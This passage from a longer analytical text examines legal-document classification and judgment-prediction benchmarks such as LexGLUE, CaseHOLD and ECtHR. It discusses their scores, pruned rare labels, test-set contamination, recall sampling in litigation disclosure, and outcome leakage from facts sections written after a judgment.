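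| SCOTUS | US Supreme Court | Opinion | Issue area | 5,000 / 1,400 / 1,400 | 14 | Yes (test 1991–2016) |
| EUR-LEX | EU legislation | One law | Subjects | 55,000 / 5,000 / 5,000 | 100 | Yes (test 2012–2016) |
| LEDGAR | Contracts in US securities filings | One provision | Main topic | 60,000 / 10,000 / 10,000 | 100 | Yes (test 2019) |
| UNFAIR-ToS | Terms of service of 50 online platforms | One sentence | Types of unfair term | 5,532 / 2,275 / 1,607 | 8, or none | Yes (test 2017) |
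| CaseHOLD | US court decisions | Passage and five summaries | The right summary | 45,000 / 3,900 / 3,900 | Choice of 5 | No |

Only ECtHR A asks how a court decided, and because its input comes from finished judgments, it is outcome-based categorisation and not forecasting.

The severability clause described earlier is a typical LEDGAR item. In UNFAIR-ToS, the model judges whether single sentences may breach EU consumer law. *ChatGPT may Pass the Bar Exam soon, but has a Long Way to Go* (Chalkidis, 2023) quotes a test item in which a company tells customers in the European Union that it offers its own procedure for resolving disputes, but not the European Commission's dispute platform, because it has no establishment in the EU. The model can answer "none" or choose among eight types of unfair term. Four let the company limit its liability, end the service, change the terms or delete content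 as it pleases, and a fifth treats use of the site as acceptance of the contract. The other three set which law applies, which courts hear disputes, and whether disputes go to arbitration. The correct answer is "none", even though the sentence is about disputes and there are labels for courts and arbitration.

EU laws usually have several labels. The EU's Publications Office tags each law with concepts from EuroVoc, a multilingual thesaurus. For example, a hypothetical regulation that fixes the import duty on rice might have the labels "tariff policy", "plant product" and "trade". The model receives the text and should return exactly these three labels. If it returns only the first two, its precision on this law is 100% and its recall is 67%.

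American judges often cite an earlier case and add a short summary of its ruling, called the holding, in parentheses. CaseHOLD hides this summary, and the model must pick it from five options. In one example, the passage mentions a city's policy and cites a 1985 federal appeals court decision. The hidden holding is that a court deciding whether a lawsuit can proceed as a class action must accept the complaint's factual allegations as true. Zheng and colleagues took the four wrong options from the holdings of other cases.

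### Where the rare labels went

Chalkidis and colleagues simplified several datasets to make them easier for newcomers and for general-purpose models. They kept 10 of the 66 articles in the Strasbourg data, dropping those that a state cannot violate, that rarely come up, or that concern procedure and not the facts of a case. EuroVoc has more than 7,000 concepts arranged in levels, and LexGLUE uses the 100 most frequent of the 127 concepts on the second level. The original LEDGAR has about 850,000 provisions and 12,500 labels, and LexGLUE uses 80,000 provisions with the 100 most frequent labels.

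Some of these cuts are harmless because they remove articles that cannot be violated. But the cuts also remove most of the labels on which models do badly, such as the rare European Convention on Human Rights articles on which the hierarchical BERT did badly in 2019. Even macro-F1 can't reveal this weakness, because it averages only over the remaining labels.

A model trained on LexGLUE's version of LEDGAR gives every contract clause one of 100 common labels, even when none fits, because it always chooses the label with the highest softmax score. LexGLUE scores don't reflect this mistake, since the test set contains no clauses outside those labels. This matters in contract review because unusual clauses are more likely to cause trouble, while a lawyer can find a standard one, such as a severability clause, without help.

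Every case in the original data for ECtHR B involves at least one allegedly violated article. In LexGLUE, 1.6% of the cases have none, because the only articles in dispute were among those dropped. The answer counted as correct for these cases is therefore that the applicant alleged no violation.

In *Large-language memorization during the classification of United States Supreme Court Cases*, Ortega, Joshi and Borkowski (2025) found that models classified the same 8,419 decisions more accurately into 15 broad topics than into 279 narrow ones. Legal-BERT's F1 was 0.79 on the broad topics and 0.60 on the narrow ones, and ordinary BERT's fell from 0.78 to 0.54. The 279 labels have only about 30 decisions each on average, including any set aside for testing, and many of the labels are similar. LexGLUE's SCOTUS task uses only the broad topics.

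### The scores of 2021

The table shows micro-F1 followed by macro-F1. The first three columns of scores date from 2021. The last column is for ChatGPT, which Chalkidis tested in March 2023 without showing it any solved examples.

| Task | SVM on word counts | BERT | Legal-BERT | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECtHR A | 62.6 / 48.9 | 71.2 / 63.6 | 70.0 / 64.0 | 55.3 / 50.6 |
| ECtHR B | 73.0 / 63.8 | 79.7 / 73.4 | 80.4 / 74.7 | 62.8 / 55.3 |
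| SCOTUS | 74.0 / 64.4 | 68.3 / 58.3 | 76.4 / 66.5 | 43.8 / 42.0 |
| EUR-LEX | 63.4 / 47.9 | 71.4 / 57.2 | 72.1 / 57.4 | 32.5 / 21.1 |
| LEDGAR | 87.0 / 81.4 | 87.6 / 81.8 | 88.2 / 83.0 | 70.1 / 56.7 |
| UNFAIR-ToS | 94.7 / 75.0 | 95.6 / 81.3 | 96.0 / 83.0 | 41.4 / 22.2 |
| CaseHOLD | 22.4 | 70.8 | 75.3 | 59.3 |

Legal-BERT had the best averages in the main comparison, 79.8 micro-F1 and 72.0 macro-F1, against 77.8 and 69.5 for ordinary BERT. Almost all of its two-point lead in micro-F1 comes from the two tasks built on US court decisions, SCOTUS (8.1 points higher) and CaseHOLD (4.5 points higher). On the other five tasks the two models are within 1.2 points of each other, and ordinary BERT is ahead on ECtHR A. Gaps of that size mean little, because when Chalkidis and colleagues trained the same model several times from different random starting points, the standard deviation of its development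 score reached 0.9 points for micro-F1 and 1.8 for macro-F1.

RoBERTa-large, a general model related to BERT, did just as well as Legal-BERT without special legal training, but it has 355 million weights, about three times as many. Its scores on the seven tests average 80.1 micro-F1 and 71.9 macro-F1. In 2021, training on legal text and using a larger network therefore gave about the same result.

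The two human rights tasks use the same kind of input and differ only in what the model predicts. Legal-BERT scored 80.4 on predicting the articles in dispute and 70.0 on predicting the articles violated, which fits the earlier finding that claims are fairly easy to predict from the facts.

#### Why word counting won on SCOTUS

Longformer, the best general-purpose neural model of standard size, scored 72.9 at classifying Supreme Court opinions, below the SVM's 74.0. The only models that beat the SVM were those pre-trained on legal text and RoBERTa-large, a larger general-purpose model that scored 75.5.

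The length of the opinions may partly explain why the neural models do worse than the SVM on SCOTUS. Ortega and colleagues give a median of 5,552 tokens, so Longformer, which stops at 4,096, misses part of most opinions. But the hierarchical BERT accepts up to 8,192 tokens and did worst of all, so length can't be the only reason. Chalkidis and colleagues point instead to vocabulary, since the SVM takes its terms and their weights from the Supreme Court opinions themselves. An opinion on federal taxation may repeat "taxpayer" and "deduction" for thirty pages, so counting those words is nearly enough to classify it. BERT starts from general English and has to learn the same associations from 5,000 examples. A good score on SCOTUS therefore shows that a model has learned the vocabulary of each field of law, but it is poor evidence that the model can follow an argument.

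#### Why it failed on CaseHOLD

On CaseHOLD, the SVM scored 22.4, while guessing among the five options would score 20. The right holding depends on how well the option fits the passage, so no word makes a holding right in general. For example, a sentence about class actions can be the right answer after one passage and the wrong one after another. If a linear classifier scores each option together with the passage, the passage adds the same amount to all five scores and doesn't affect which option ranks highest.

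BERT's attention can compare the words of the passage with those of each option, and BERT scored 70.8 on CaseHOLD without any legal pre-training. CaseHOLD therefore requires more than word counting, but it is less clear whether it requires legal reasoning. A model could get many questions right by noticing that the passage and one option concern the same narrow subject, and no question requires it to apply a holding to new facts.

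#### Why 96 on UNFAIR-ToS is less than it seems

The UNFAIR-ToS scores are the highest in the table and the easiest to misread, because 95.5% of the sentences have no unfair term. The scoring adds an artificial "none" label, so a program that always answered "none" would have a micro-F1 of about 95 if the test set has the same share of harmless sentences. That is above the SVM's score and within about a point of Legal-BERT's. The program's macro-F1 would be only about 11, because it would score zero on all eight kinds of unfair term. Legal-BERT's macro-F1 of 83.0, rather than its micro-F1, therefore shows that it learned the task.

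### Unchecked labels and no human score

Chalkidis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure human performance on any LexGLUE task. The labels come mostly from official records, which they expect to be reliable, but they did not have experts relabel a sample because it would have cost too much.

Legal-BERT's score of 88.2 on LEDGAR is hard to interpret without knowing how often two careful contract lawyers would agree on a provision's main topic. If they would agree on only 90% of the provisions, the model was already close to the best score that could be expected in 2021, but if they would agree on 99%, it made many real mistakes. Some provisions combine two topics, such as the governing law and the courts that will hear disputes, and LEDGAR allows only one label.

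The average also depends on which tasks it includes. Chalkidis and colleagues considered an eighth dataset, in which a model has to mark the exact words in a contract that state, for example, the governing law or the agreement date. Every model scored roughly 10 to 20% on it. The researchers looked through the data by hand, found several points that needed more thought, and left the task out. They may well have been right, but including the task would have made the averages much lower.

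The LexGLUE paper also lists other gaps. The benchmark covers only English. Because companies treat many contracts as trade secrets, it includes only online platforms' terms of service and contracts made public under US securities law.

### Later models

By 2023 the question was whether anyone still needed to train a special model. Chalkidis gave ChatGPT up to 1,000 test items from each task, with a question and the list of possible labels, for a total cost of about $26. Its seven micro-F1 scores average 52, far below Legal-BERT's 79.8. (Chalkidis reports 49.0 against 78.9, using harmonic means, which pull the average towards the lowest scores.)

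Chalkidis compares these scores with random guessing, which is a weak baseline. ChatGPT easily beats it on every task, including UNFAIR-ToS, where random guessing scores 2.9 and ChatGPT scored 41.4. But always answering "none" on UNFAIR-ToS would score about 95, so ChatGPT must have found unfair terms in many harmless sentences. Adding eight solved examples to the prompt raised its score to 64.7, perhaps because they showed how often "none" is right. On EUR-LEX and LEDGAR, which have 100 labels each, eight examples lowered the scores from 32.5 to 24.8 and from 70.1 to 62.1, respectively. Chalkidis suspects that the examples biased the model towards the few labels they contained.

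Ortega and colleagues got a better result from a language model in 2025. On the 15 broad Supreme Court topics, DeepSeek reached an F1 of 0.820, against 0.791 for Legal-BERT. On the 279 narrow topics the two were nearly level, at 0.598 and 0.602. They describe the DeepSeek method as prompt-based, but they also fine-tuned the model and added a classification layer. The prompt itself can't have helped much. The solved examples in its short version are numbered one off from the topic list above them, so a case about drug tests for political candidates is labelled "Attorneys" instead of "Privacy". Llama 3, which they only prompted, reached 0.577 at best. The gain over Legal-BERT therefore probably came from fine-tuning a larger model on longer extracts.

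The most recent broad comparison is *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), from the information company Thomson Reuters. It tests the company's own model and its competitors on EUR-LEX, LEDGAR, SCOTUS and one in-house classification task. The averages across these tasks can't be compared directly with those from 2021 because they include the in-house task.

| Model | Classification | US bar exam questions | Legal agent tasks |
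|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.2 | 95.9 | 55.5 |
| Thomson-1.0-Large | 70.9 | 90.8 | 85.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.5 | 94.7 | 86.9 |
| Qwen3.6 35B (small) | 70.4 | 80.1 | 69.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0 | 93.6 | 76.1 |

The models differ widely on the agent tasks, which involve longer pieces of legal work, but hardly at all on classification. A small open model ties with Claude Opus 4.8 on classification, and Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks first there but last on the agent tasks. A firm choosing software by its classification scores would therefore learn little about how it handles other work.

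Models that answer more than 90% of bar exam questions correctly score only about 70 when classifying documents, most likely because many of the labels follow the conventions of a particular catalogue. An excellent trade lawyer who had never used EuroVoc would not know which concepts the Publications Office attaches to a regulation on rice. A fine-tuned BERT learns these conventions from 55,000 examples, while a prompted model must infer them from the label names. Errors in the labels would have a similar effect on scores, and nobody can separate the two effects without a human score for comparison.

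*Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (November 2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon reached a macro-F1 of 86.0 on UNFAIR-ToS using a "playbook" of decision rules learned from data. The paper merges the eight unfair types into two groups, substantive and procedural, so confusing two types within a group does not lower the score. This makes the task easier than the one on which Legal-BERT scored 83.0. On the simplest question, whether a sentence is unfair at all, the F1 was 86.4, which means that one of the strongest models of late 2026 still misses unfair terms, raises false alarms, or both.

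LegalBench is a larger collection of 162 subtasks, 118 of which involve interpreting legal texts, many of them contract clauses. It also separates models poorly. In tests by Chen, Parker and colleagues, the large models score between 76.8 and 84.3. Gemma 4, a small open model with 31 billion weights, scores 83.1, and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 81.8.

### When the test is in the training data

A modern language model is trained on a large part of the public internet, including court opinions, EU laws and very likely the benchmarks themselves. The paper by Ortega and colleagues does not test whether models have memorised Supreme Court cases, although its title suggests that it found they had. Its results only compare the accuracy of different models and methods, and it mostly uses "memory" to mean how much text a model can take in at once. A test for memorisation could compare a model's results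 on opinions from before and after the end of its training, or give the model the first lines of an opinion and check whether it continues word for word.

The suspicion of contamination is still reasonable. Supreme Court opinions are public, the Supreme Court Database publishes their topics, and LexGLUE's test sets have been online with their labels since the benchmark's release. In mild contamination, a model's training data includes the test documents but not their labels. This probably applies to Legal-BERT and CaseLaw-BERT, whose pre-training text includes US court decisions, and it may explain part of their lead on SCOTUS. In severe contamination, the training data also includes the labels, so the model can give the right answer without inferring it from the document.

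Suppose a model correctly classifies 70% of unfamiliar documents and 95% of those whose labels it saw in training. If 40% of the test set was in its training data, it scores 80% (0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 70). If the next version has seen 80% of the test set and is otherwise no better, it scores 90%. The developer would report a ten-point improvement, although both versions would still score 70% on a law firm's unpublished contracts.

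A model that has memorized old Supreme Court opinions is useful to an archivist who wants to sort them, but that doesn't help with a confidential contract, a new regulation or a pending case. Judgment prediction is the task most vulnerable to memorization, because a model can learn the answer from the published judgment without ever seeing the benchmark file.

There is some indirect evidence that contamination is not severe in document classification. If the models of 2026 had memorised most of the labels in EUR-LEX, LEDGAR and SCOTUS, they should score well above 70, but they do not. They may still have memorised some of the labels.

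Chen, Parker and colleagues keep their tests private so that the items don't end up in public training data. Their legal experts wrote more than 11,000 items for 20 internal benchmarks, which they can replace when models come close to full marks. However, outsiders can't check the questions or the answers, and the company that wrote the tests also built one of the models.

### Did a small model memorise Taiwanese sentences?

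Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2026) claim in *TW-LegalBench* to see memorisation in judgment prediction. Their benchmark combines Taiwanese law exams with 14,325 criminal judgments from 2013 to 2024. They tested judgment prediction on 535 of the judgments, five for each of 107 types of crime. A model receives the facts and must produce the applicable provisions and the ruling, including the sentence.

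Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted the prison term to within three months in 50.3% of cases. Llama-Taiwan 8B, a far smaller model trained on Taiwanese text, did so in 56.8%, but it did much worse in the exams. It answered 44.9% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, against 81.0% for Claude, and fully earned 5 of the 580 scoring points in the essays, against 160 for Claude. Chen, Yeh and colleagues infer that its training data contained many court judgments and that it predicts prison terms from memorized judgments, without legal reasoning.

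The first half of that inference is plausible, but the second conflates two kinds of memory. A model might remember the test cases themselves, which would be contamination. Or it might have learned from thousands of other judgments what sentence Taiwanese courts usually give for a certain offence, which is the purpose of supervised learning. Either would lead the model to predict sentences well but do poorly on exams.

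Other results in the same paper count against memorization of the test cases. If Llama-Taiwan had memorized the judgments, its rulings should closely resemble the real ones. But it scored 0.41 on a measure of shared words, while Claude, which had no special Taiwanese training, scored 0.56. Llama-Taiwan should also have reproduced the provisions the court applied, but it got only 9.9% of them right. This second point is weaker, because 9.9% was the best result among the 12 models with a published citation score, and the scoring takes subdivisions of an article into account.

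The lead is uncertain. With at most 535 cases, chance alone could produce a gap of about six points between two models, and the actual gap is 6.5. Some of the cases ended in a fine or detention, so there are fewer prison terms and the gap that chance could produce is larger. On a second measure, error relative to the length of the sentence, Claude is slightly ahead (0.907 against 0.898). Breeze, the other Taiwanese model that Chen, Yeh and colleagues suspect of memorising, was within three months in only 31.9% of cases, behind GPT-5 at 40.4%. Llama-Taiwan's essays are a poor measure of its knowledge because they often became stuck in repetition.

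Chen, Yeh and colleagues checked the multiple-choice questions for contamination by comparing exam years from 2020 to 2024. They found no drop in accuracy for the later years, which is evidence against it. They did not do the same for the judgments. Llama-Taiwan came out in April 2024, so rulings from the months after that can't have been in its training data, and a clear fall in accuracy on them would be evidence of contamination. A simpler check would be to predict, for every case, the median sentence for that offence in the 13,790 judgments set aside for training. If this prediction is also within three months of the actual sentence about half the time, memorization of individual cases isn't needed to explain Llama-Taiwan's result. Contamination is a real possibility here, as Chen, Yeh and colleagues say it is for all such data, but they have not shown it.

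### Checking a classifier in a real case

Lawyers have used document classifiers for years in civil litigation, where they have to check the results themselves. Each side must usually hand over the relevant documents it holds, a process called disclosure in England and discovery in the United States. A large company may have a million emails and files that could be relevant, too many for anyone to read. Its lawyers label some of them as relevant or irrelevant, train a classifier on these, and use it to rank the rest. They then read down from the top of the ranking, stop at some point, and put the remaining documents in a discard pile unread.

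The opposing side will want to know how many relevant documents are in the pile. Nobody can count them without reading it, but the lawyers can draw a random sample from it and read that. The estimate of recall is then:

recall = relevant documents found / (relevant documents found + size of discard pile × share of sample that is relevant)

Suppose the lawyers read 120,000 of a million documents and find 48,000 relevant ones. They then draw a random sample of 2,000 from the remaining 880,000, and 10 of these (0.5%) are relevant. The unread documents should therefore include about 4,400 relevant ones, so recall is 48,000 / 52,400, or about 92%.

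Ten is a small number, and another sample might have contained six or fifteen. The 95% confidence interval for the share is about 0.24% to 0.92%, which corresponds to 2,100 to 8,100 missed documents and a recall of 86% to 96%. A larger sample narrows the range, as the second row of the table shows.

| Relevant documents found | Relevant in the sample | Estimated number missed | Estimated recall | 95% range |
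|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48,000 | 10 of 2,000 | 4,400 | 92% | 86–96% |
| 48,000 | 40 of 8,000 | 4,400 | 92% | 89–94% |
| 4,000 | 10 of 2,000 | 4,400 | 48% | 33–65% |

In the third row, the review has missed more than half of the relevant documents, even though only one in 200 documents in the discard pile is relevant, the same share as in the first row. A lawyer could truthfully cite that share in court, but it is misleading here because relevant documents are rare in this case. Readers can interpret the share only by comparing it with the number of relevant documents the review found.

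LexGLUE has a label for every test document, so its scores don't have to be estimated from a sample, but they measure performance on documents from outside the dispute. A sample from the collection in dispute includes unusual documents in the proportion in which they occur there, and a model can't do well on it by remembering a public test set. The sample also tests the classifier together with the lawyers' decision about where to stop reading, which no benchmark includes.

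F1 would even be misleading about the first review. The lawyers read 120,000 documents to find 48,000 relevant ones, a precision of 40%, with a recall of 92%. They chose to read many irrelevant documents in order to miss few relevant ones, and they may be quite satisfied with the result. But their F1 is only 0.56, which looks like a failure next to the scores in LexGLUE, because F1 treats reading an irrelevant document and missing a relevant one as equally bad.

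The sample also has weaknesses. Someone has to read 2,000 documents in every case, and the results come too late to help anyone choose the software, which benchmarks can do. An email that would decide the case counts the same as a forwarded meeting invitation. The estimate also depends on the reviewer's judgement. If the reviewer overlooks half of the relevant documents in the sample, the estimate of missed documents is half of what it should be, and recall looks better than it is. The remedy is to have a second lawyer label part of the sample independently, which was never done for LexGLUE's labels.

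## Judgments written after the decision as input

Researchers test most judgment prediction models on the facts section of the finished judgment, which nobody has when a prediction would be useful. Lawyers who test a classifier during disclosure, by contrast, use the same emails and files that they need to sort. Anything in the facts section that did not exist earlier is leakage, and a model that relies on leakage will do worse on a pending case than its test score suggests.

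### How a facts section comes to fit the outcome

Suppose a factory worker claims that he lost his job for reporting a safety problem. His claim form might read:

> I told my manager on 2 May that the guard on the cutting machine was broken, and she sacked me for it the next day.

Months later, the tribunal might write:

> The claimant, who had two written warnings for lateness, first mentioned the machine guard on 4 May, the day after his dismissal.

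The two sides disagreed about when the worker reported the guard, and the tribunal accepted the employer's date. The warnings are new and come from the employer. The word "broken" is gone, because the guard's condition stopped mattering once the tribunal had settled the date, and "first mentioned" draws attention to the delay. The sentence doesn't state the outcome, but the claim has plainly failed, since a report on 4 May can't have caused a dismissal on 3 May.

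A court has to state in its judgment which account it believes and justify the result, so judges properly leave out what has no bearing on that result. Medvedeva and McBride quote Tippett and colleagues, who call the facts in judgments "highly selective summaries of the original case record".

Before the hearing, the worker's lawyer may have known both dates but not which one the tribunal would believe. That may have been the only real question in the case, and the tribunal's sentence contains the answer. Leakage differs from a shortcut, which predicts the outcome without being a legal ground for it. The date is leakage, but it is also a sound legal ground for rejecting the claim. A phrase such as "the claimant failed to establish" is both leakage and a shortcut.

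### The 2016 study and its critics

In *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*, Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues (2016) gave the most detailed argument for using facts sections anyway. They collected 584 cases in English under three articles of the Convention: 250 on torture and inhuman treatment, 80 on fair trial, and 254 on private and family life. Half of the cases under each article ended in a violation, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

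The classifier, a linear SVM, used the 2,000 most frequent sequences of one to four words and 30 "topics", groups of sequences that tend to occur in the same cases. With the topics and the part of the facts section that describes the circumstances of the case, it was right in 79% of cases on average.

The circumstances alone gave 76% accuracy, while the section with the legal arguments and the Court's reasons gave only 62%. Aletras and colleagues cautiously read this as support for legal realism, the view that judges respond mainly to the facts of a case and less to legal rules. They also mention a simpler explanation for the 62%, which is that 360 of the 584 cases had no such section in the data. They attribute the missing sections to complaints that the Court declared inadmissible. But only 292 cases ended without a violation, so at least 68 of the missing sections must have another cause,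 perhaps a fault in the extraction.

The extraction also had a more serious fault. According to Medvedeva and colleagues, it left in some arguments in which the Court referred to the outcome, which made the accuracy too high. A later model without this fault averaged 75% over nine articles.

Aletras and colleagues wanted to know whether a program could predict decisions from applications and briefs, but they couldn't get these documents. They used the facts section of each judgment as a "(crude) proxy" and gave three reasons for doing so. The Court has limited powers to investigate, so it usually takes the facts from the national courts that heard the dispute first. It can't openly show bias, so it has to describe events neutrally. And in most of the judgments they had looked at, the parties seemed to accept the facts and disagree only about their legal significance. They acknowledged that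 the assumption needed more evidence.

Pasquale and Cashwell (2018), in *Prediction, Persuasion, and the Jurisprudence of Behaviorism*, were not persuaded, and compare the method to "predicting" whether a judge had cereal for breakfast yesterday from a nutritional analysis of what was on the plate. In their view, a court with limited powers to investigate can still highlight convenient facts and omit awkward ones, and it has a reason to hide any bias because it can't admit to it. Aletras and colleagues don't indicate how much the limits on investigation reduce this problem. The parties' agreement concerns the facts as the judgment presents them, but a forecaster needs to know how the parties described them before the Court wrote its version.

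They also object to the choice of cases. In 2015 the Court rejected or struck out about 83,700 applications and gave 891 judgments on the merits. Most of the rejected applications failed on procedural rules, so a dataset that leaves out nearly all of them is poorly suited to testing whether judges follow rules.

The point about national courts is the strongest argument in the defence, but it applies mainly to Strasbourg. A complaint gets there only after national courts have dealt with it, so its facts are more settled than those of a new employment claim. Strasbourg should therefore be where a facts section is most likely to be an adequate substitute for earlier documents. But only a comparison could show how much the facts sections differ from those documents, and neither side in this dispute had them.

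### The same cases with earlier text

Medvedeva and colleagues made that comparison in 2021, using the summaries that the Court publishes when it communicates a case to the government. They linked each summary to the later decision and trained the same kinds of model twice on the same cases, once with the summaries and once with the facts sections. The models predicted whether the Court would find any violation. If the Court had declared a complaint inadmissible on its merits, the case counted as "no violation".

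The table shows macro-F1 by the year of the decision. Each model was trained only on cases from earlier years.

| Model and input | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical BERT, facts section | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| Hierarchical BERT, earlier summary | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| SVM, facts section | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| SVM, earlier summary | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.61 |

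For 2019, the hierarchical BERT scored 0.92 with the facts sections and 0.64 with the summaries. Its accuracy with the summaries was 65%, while always answering "violation" would have been right in 58% of the 540 cases. Medvedeva and McBride cite the two scores, but 2019 had the largest gap between them. From 2016 to 2018, the gap was 16 to 18 points.

The table also casts doubt on the progress from word counts to neural networks, because the neural model's advantage came almost entirely on text written after the decision. With facts sections, the hierarchical BERT beat the SVM by 5 to 13 points from 2016 to 2019. With the summaries written before the decision, it was never more than two points ahead in those years.

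The difference in length does not explain the gap. The facts sections average about 2,000 words and the summaries 1,800. When Medvedeva and colleagues cut the facts sections to the length of the summaries, the SVM's score for 2019 rose slightly, to 0.83.

The 0.92 is still surprisingly high, because this version of the hierarchical model used only the first eight paragraphs of a text, and a facts section generally opens with the applicant and the earlier proceedings. The model may have distinguished the types of document. For an inadmissible complaint, the later text presumably came from an admissibility decision instead of a judgment, and decisions and judgments may open differently, whereas the summaries all have the same form. This would still be leakage, since the type of document depends on the outcome, but it would have little to do with how the Court describes events. Medvedeva and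 colleagues report no test of this explanation.

Medvedeva and colleagues also could not explain why the advantage of the facts sections vanished in 2020. The hierarchical BERT correctly classified 92% of that year's cases without a violation but only 38% of those with one. The researchers checked the length, vocabulary and countries of the cases and found nothing unusual. Contamination may have raised the model's scores on earlier years, because it builds on LEGAL-BERT, whose pre-training text includes Strasbourg cases but probably few from 2020. However, that does not explain why the score of the SVM, which has no pre-training, also fell.

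#### What the earlier text lacks

Besides the leakage, the two texts differ in that the summary gives only the applicant's side, while the facts section includes the state's side and the results of the investigation. Some of the gap may therefore come from legally relevant information that the summary lacks. The hierarchical BERT's results for 2019 fit this explanation. With the summaries, its F1 was 0.67 for violations and 0.61 for non-violations, as one might expect if the text favours the applicant.

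Later information can also improve predictions without being leakage, if it predates the decision. Medvedeva and colleagues describe an American study by Branting and colleagues, who predicted whether a bar association would investigate complaints about lawyers. The best F1 was 0.52 using only the text of the complaints. It rose to 0.70 when the models also received the codes that staff had assigned to the allegations on intake, before the decision on whether to investigate.

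So the 28 points measure more than leakage. A comparison that also gave the models the government's observations, which arrive before the judgment, would measure leakage more accurately. For an applicant who wants a forecast when the Court communicates the case, however, 0.64 is the relevant score, because the applicant doesn't have the missing information either.

### Few datasets predate the decision

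Such tests are rare. Medvedeva and McBride found 12 papers with suitable data among 171, and only seven of the 12 used text. The 12 papers cover nine courts and report scores between 56% and 79%.

Most text-based results are at the lower end of the range. Models given plaintiffs' claims were right 67% of the time, and models given complaints were right 61% of the time. A study that predicted German tax appeals from the lower court's decision reached an F1 of 57%. A study of US asylum decisions that added data on weather and news trends reached 79%. Papers with unsuitable data report up to 99% for French courts and 98% for Strasbourg.

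This contrast doesn't measure the effect of leakage, because the courts, the labels and the share of each outcome all differ. Measuring that effect requires a comparison on the same cases. But the survey shows that almost none of the field's high scores come from documents a lawyer would have had before the decision.

Medvedeva and McBride accept finished judgments as training data, since imperfect examples may still help a model. They object to testing on them, so they reject CAIL2018 and the Strasbourg tasks in LexGLUE as benchmarks for predicting future decisions. They prefer to collect test documents while cases are pending and wait for the courts to decide. As an example of the risk, they cite ADELE, an academic project whose website lets users enter a claim in a VAT dispute and receive a prediction, although its developers neither trained nor tested the system on claims written by users.

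The practice has continued since the survey. *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* (2025) predicts rulings on the right to a fair trial from facts "as documented by the ECtHR post-ruling". In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the facts and the relevant national law from recent judgments on freedom of expression. They also gave it the list of precedents that the Court cites in its reasoning, which is not available before the judgment.

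Even with this help, GPT-5.4 was right in only 77% to 82% of 22 cases, depending on the prompt. Always answering "violation" would have been right in 77%, so leakage doesn't guarantee a high score. A prompted model has not been trained on thousands of facts sections with their outcomes, so it has had less chance to learn which wording goes with which result.

Suitable data exists where researchers can get court filings. Lera and colleagues bought theirs and used only what was on record at the time, and 61% of their forecasts were correct.

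### Searching judgments for giveaway phrases

If judgments are the only documents available, researchers could try to remove the leakage from them. Watson and colleagues tried this with their 33,158 claims from the UK Employment Tribunal.

For each claim, the models received a short description, such as "discrimination due to age", and a summary of the facts that averaged about 80 tokens. Language models had written both from the judgment. The prompt for the summaries was designed to exclude the outcome, but for 289 of the 1,128 test claims, at least one of two annotators found that the text revealed it.

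Of the claims, 39.5% were labelled wins, 48.8% losses and the rest "other", for example because the tribunal had only allowed the claim to go on to another hearing. DeepSeek labelled the 32,030 training claims, and a human expert who read the full judgments labelled the test claims. "Loss" includes claims that the claimant settled or withdrew as well as claims that the tribunal struck out. A claimant who accepted a generous offer therefore counts as having lost, and the models partly had to predict whether the parties would settle.

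Two law PhD students who specialised in employment law made predictions from the same descriptions and summaries. They scored a macro-F1 of about 51, against 62.27 for an SVM that counts three-word sequences. DeepSeek scored 47 without solved examples and 54 with five. The SVM had learned from 32,030 labelled claims which kinds tend to succeed, while the students' instructions suggested about a minute and a half per claim, so the SVM's lead over them is not evidence of better legal judgement. The students and the SVM also had access to the same leakage.

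Nearly all the trained classifiers did better on the 289 claims with a revealed outcome than on the others. To find the words responsible, Watson and colleagues had DeepSeek mark which of the 5,000 three-word sequences that the SVM used might disclose the result. It flagged 200, including "claimant failed to" and "respondents failed to". They then trained and tested models with and without the flagged sequences.

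| Sequences in training | Sequences in testing | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All 5,000 | All 5,000 | 62.27 |
| The 200 flagged | The 200 flagged | 56.07 |
| All 5,000 | The 4,800 not flagged | 60.85 |
| The 4,800 not flagged | The 4,800 not flagged | 61.62 |

A baseline that always answers "loss" would score about 22 if the test claims have the same mix of outcomes as the whole dataset. The flagged sequences alone are therefore enough to achieve most of the full model's performance. Removing them only at test time lowered the score by 1.42 points, and a model trained and tested without them scored within 0.65 points of the original. Watson and colleagues conclude that models use leakage when it is present but can still use other information in the text, so judgments remain usable if researchers check them for leakage first.

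#### Why the cleaned score proves little

The score of 56.07 is a reason to distrust the 61.62. If 200 sequences are enough to score 56 points, but removing them lowers the score by less than one point, the other 4,800 must contain much of the same information. The experiment can't show whether this is legitimate information about the dispute or leakage that DeepSeek missed.

DeepSeek could easily have missed some sequences that reveal the result, because three-word sequences overlap. "The claimant failed to prove" contains "the claimant failed", "claimant failed to" and "failed to prove". If only "claimant failed to" is on the list, the other two still reveal the result.

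A law professor and a PhD candidate checked 30 of the sequences without seeing DeepSeek's answers. They agreed with each other on 73%. DeepSeek agreed with the PhD candidate on 67% and with the professor on 53%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing on a yes-or-no question. Watson and colleagues reply that the experiments need a list that covers most of the strong cues, even if some entries are wrong. But the check can't show that the list does this, because only 10 of the 30 sequences came from the 4,800 that DeepSeek had not flagged. If 5% of those 4,800 were leakage, 240 leaky sequences would remain, more than DeepSeek flagged.

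The list probably also includes sequences that are not leakage. The flagged sequence "unauthorised deduction from" counts strongly towards a win, but an unauthorised deduction from wages is a type of claim, which the claimant can name on the form. If wage claims succeed more often than discrimination claims, a model may properly use that. "Claimant failed to" is ambiguous, because a claimant may have failed to prove the case or failed to turn up for a shift. Some of the 56.07 may therefore come from information that was available before the decision, in which case the models depend less on leakage than Watson and colleagues suggest.

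The differences are also small for a test of this size. With 1,128 claims, 1.42 points are very roughly 16 claims and 0.65 points are very roughly seven, and either difference could be due to chance.

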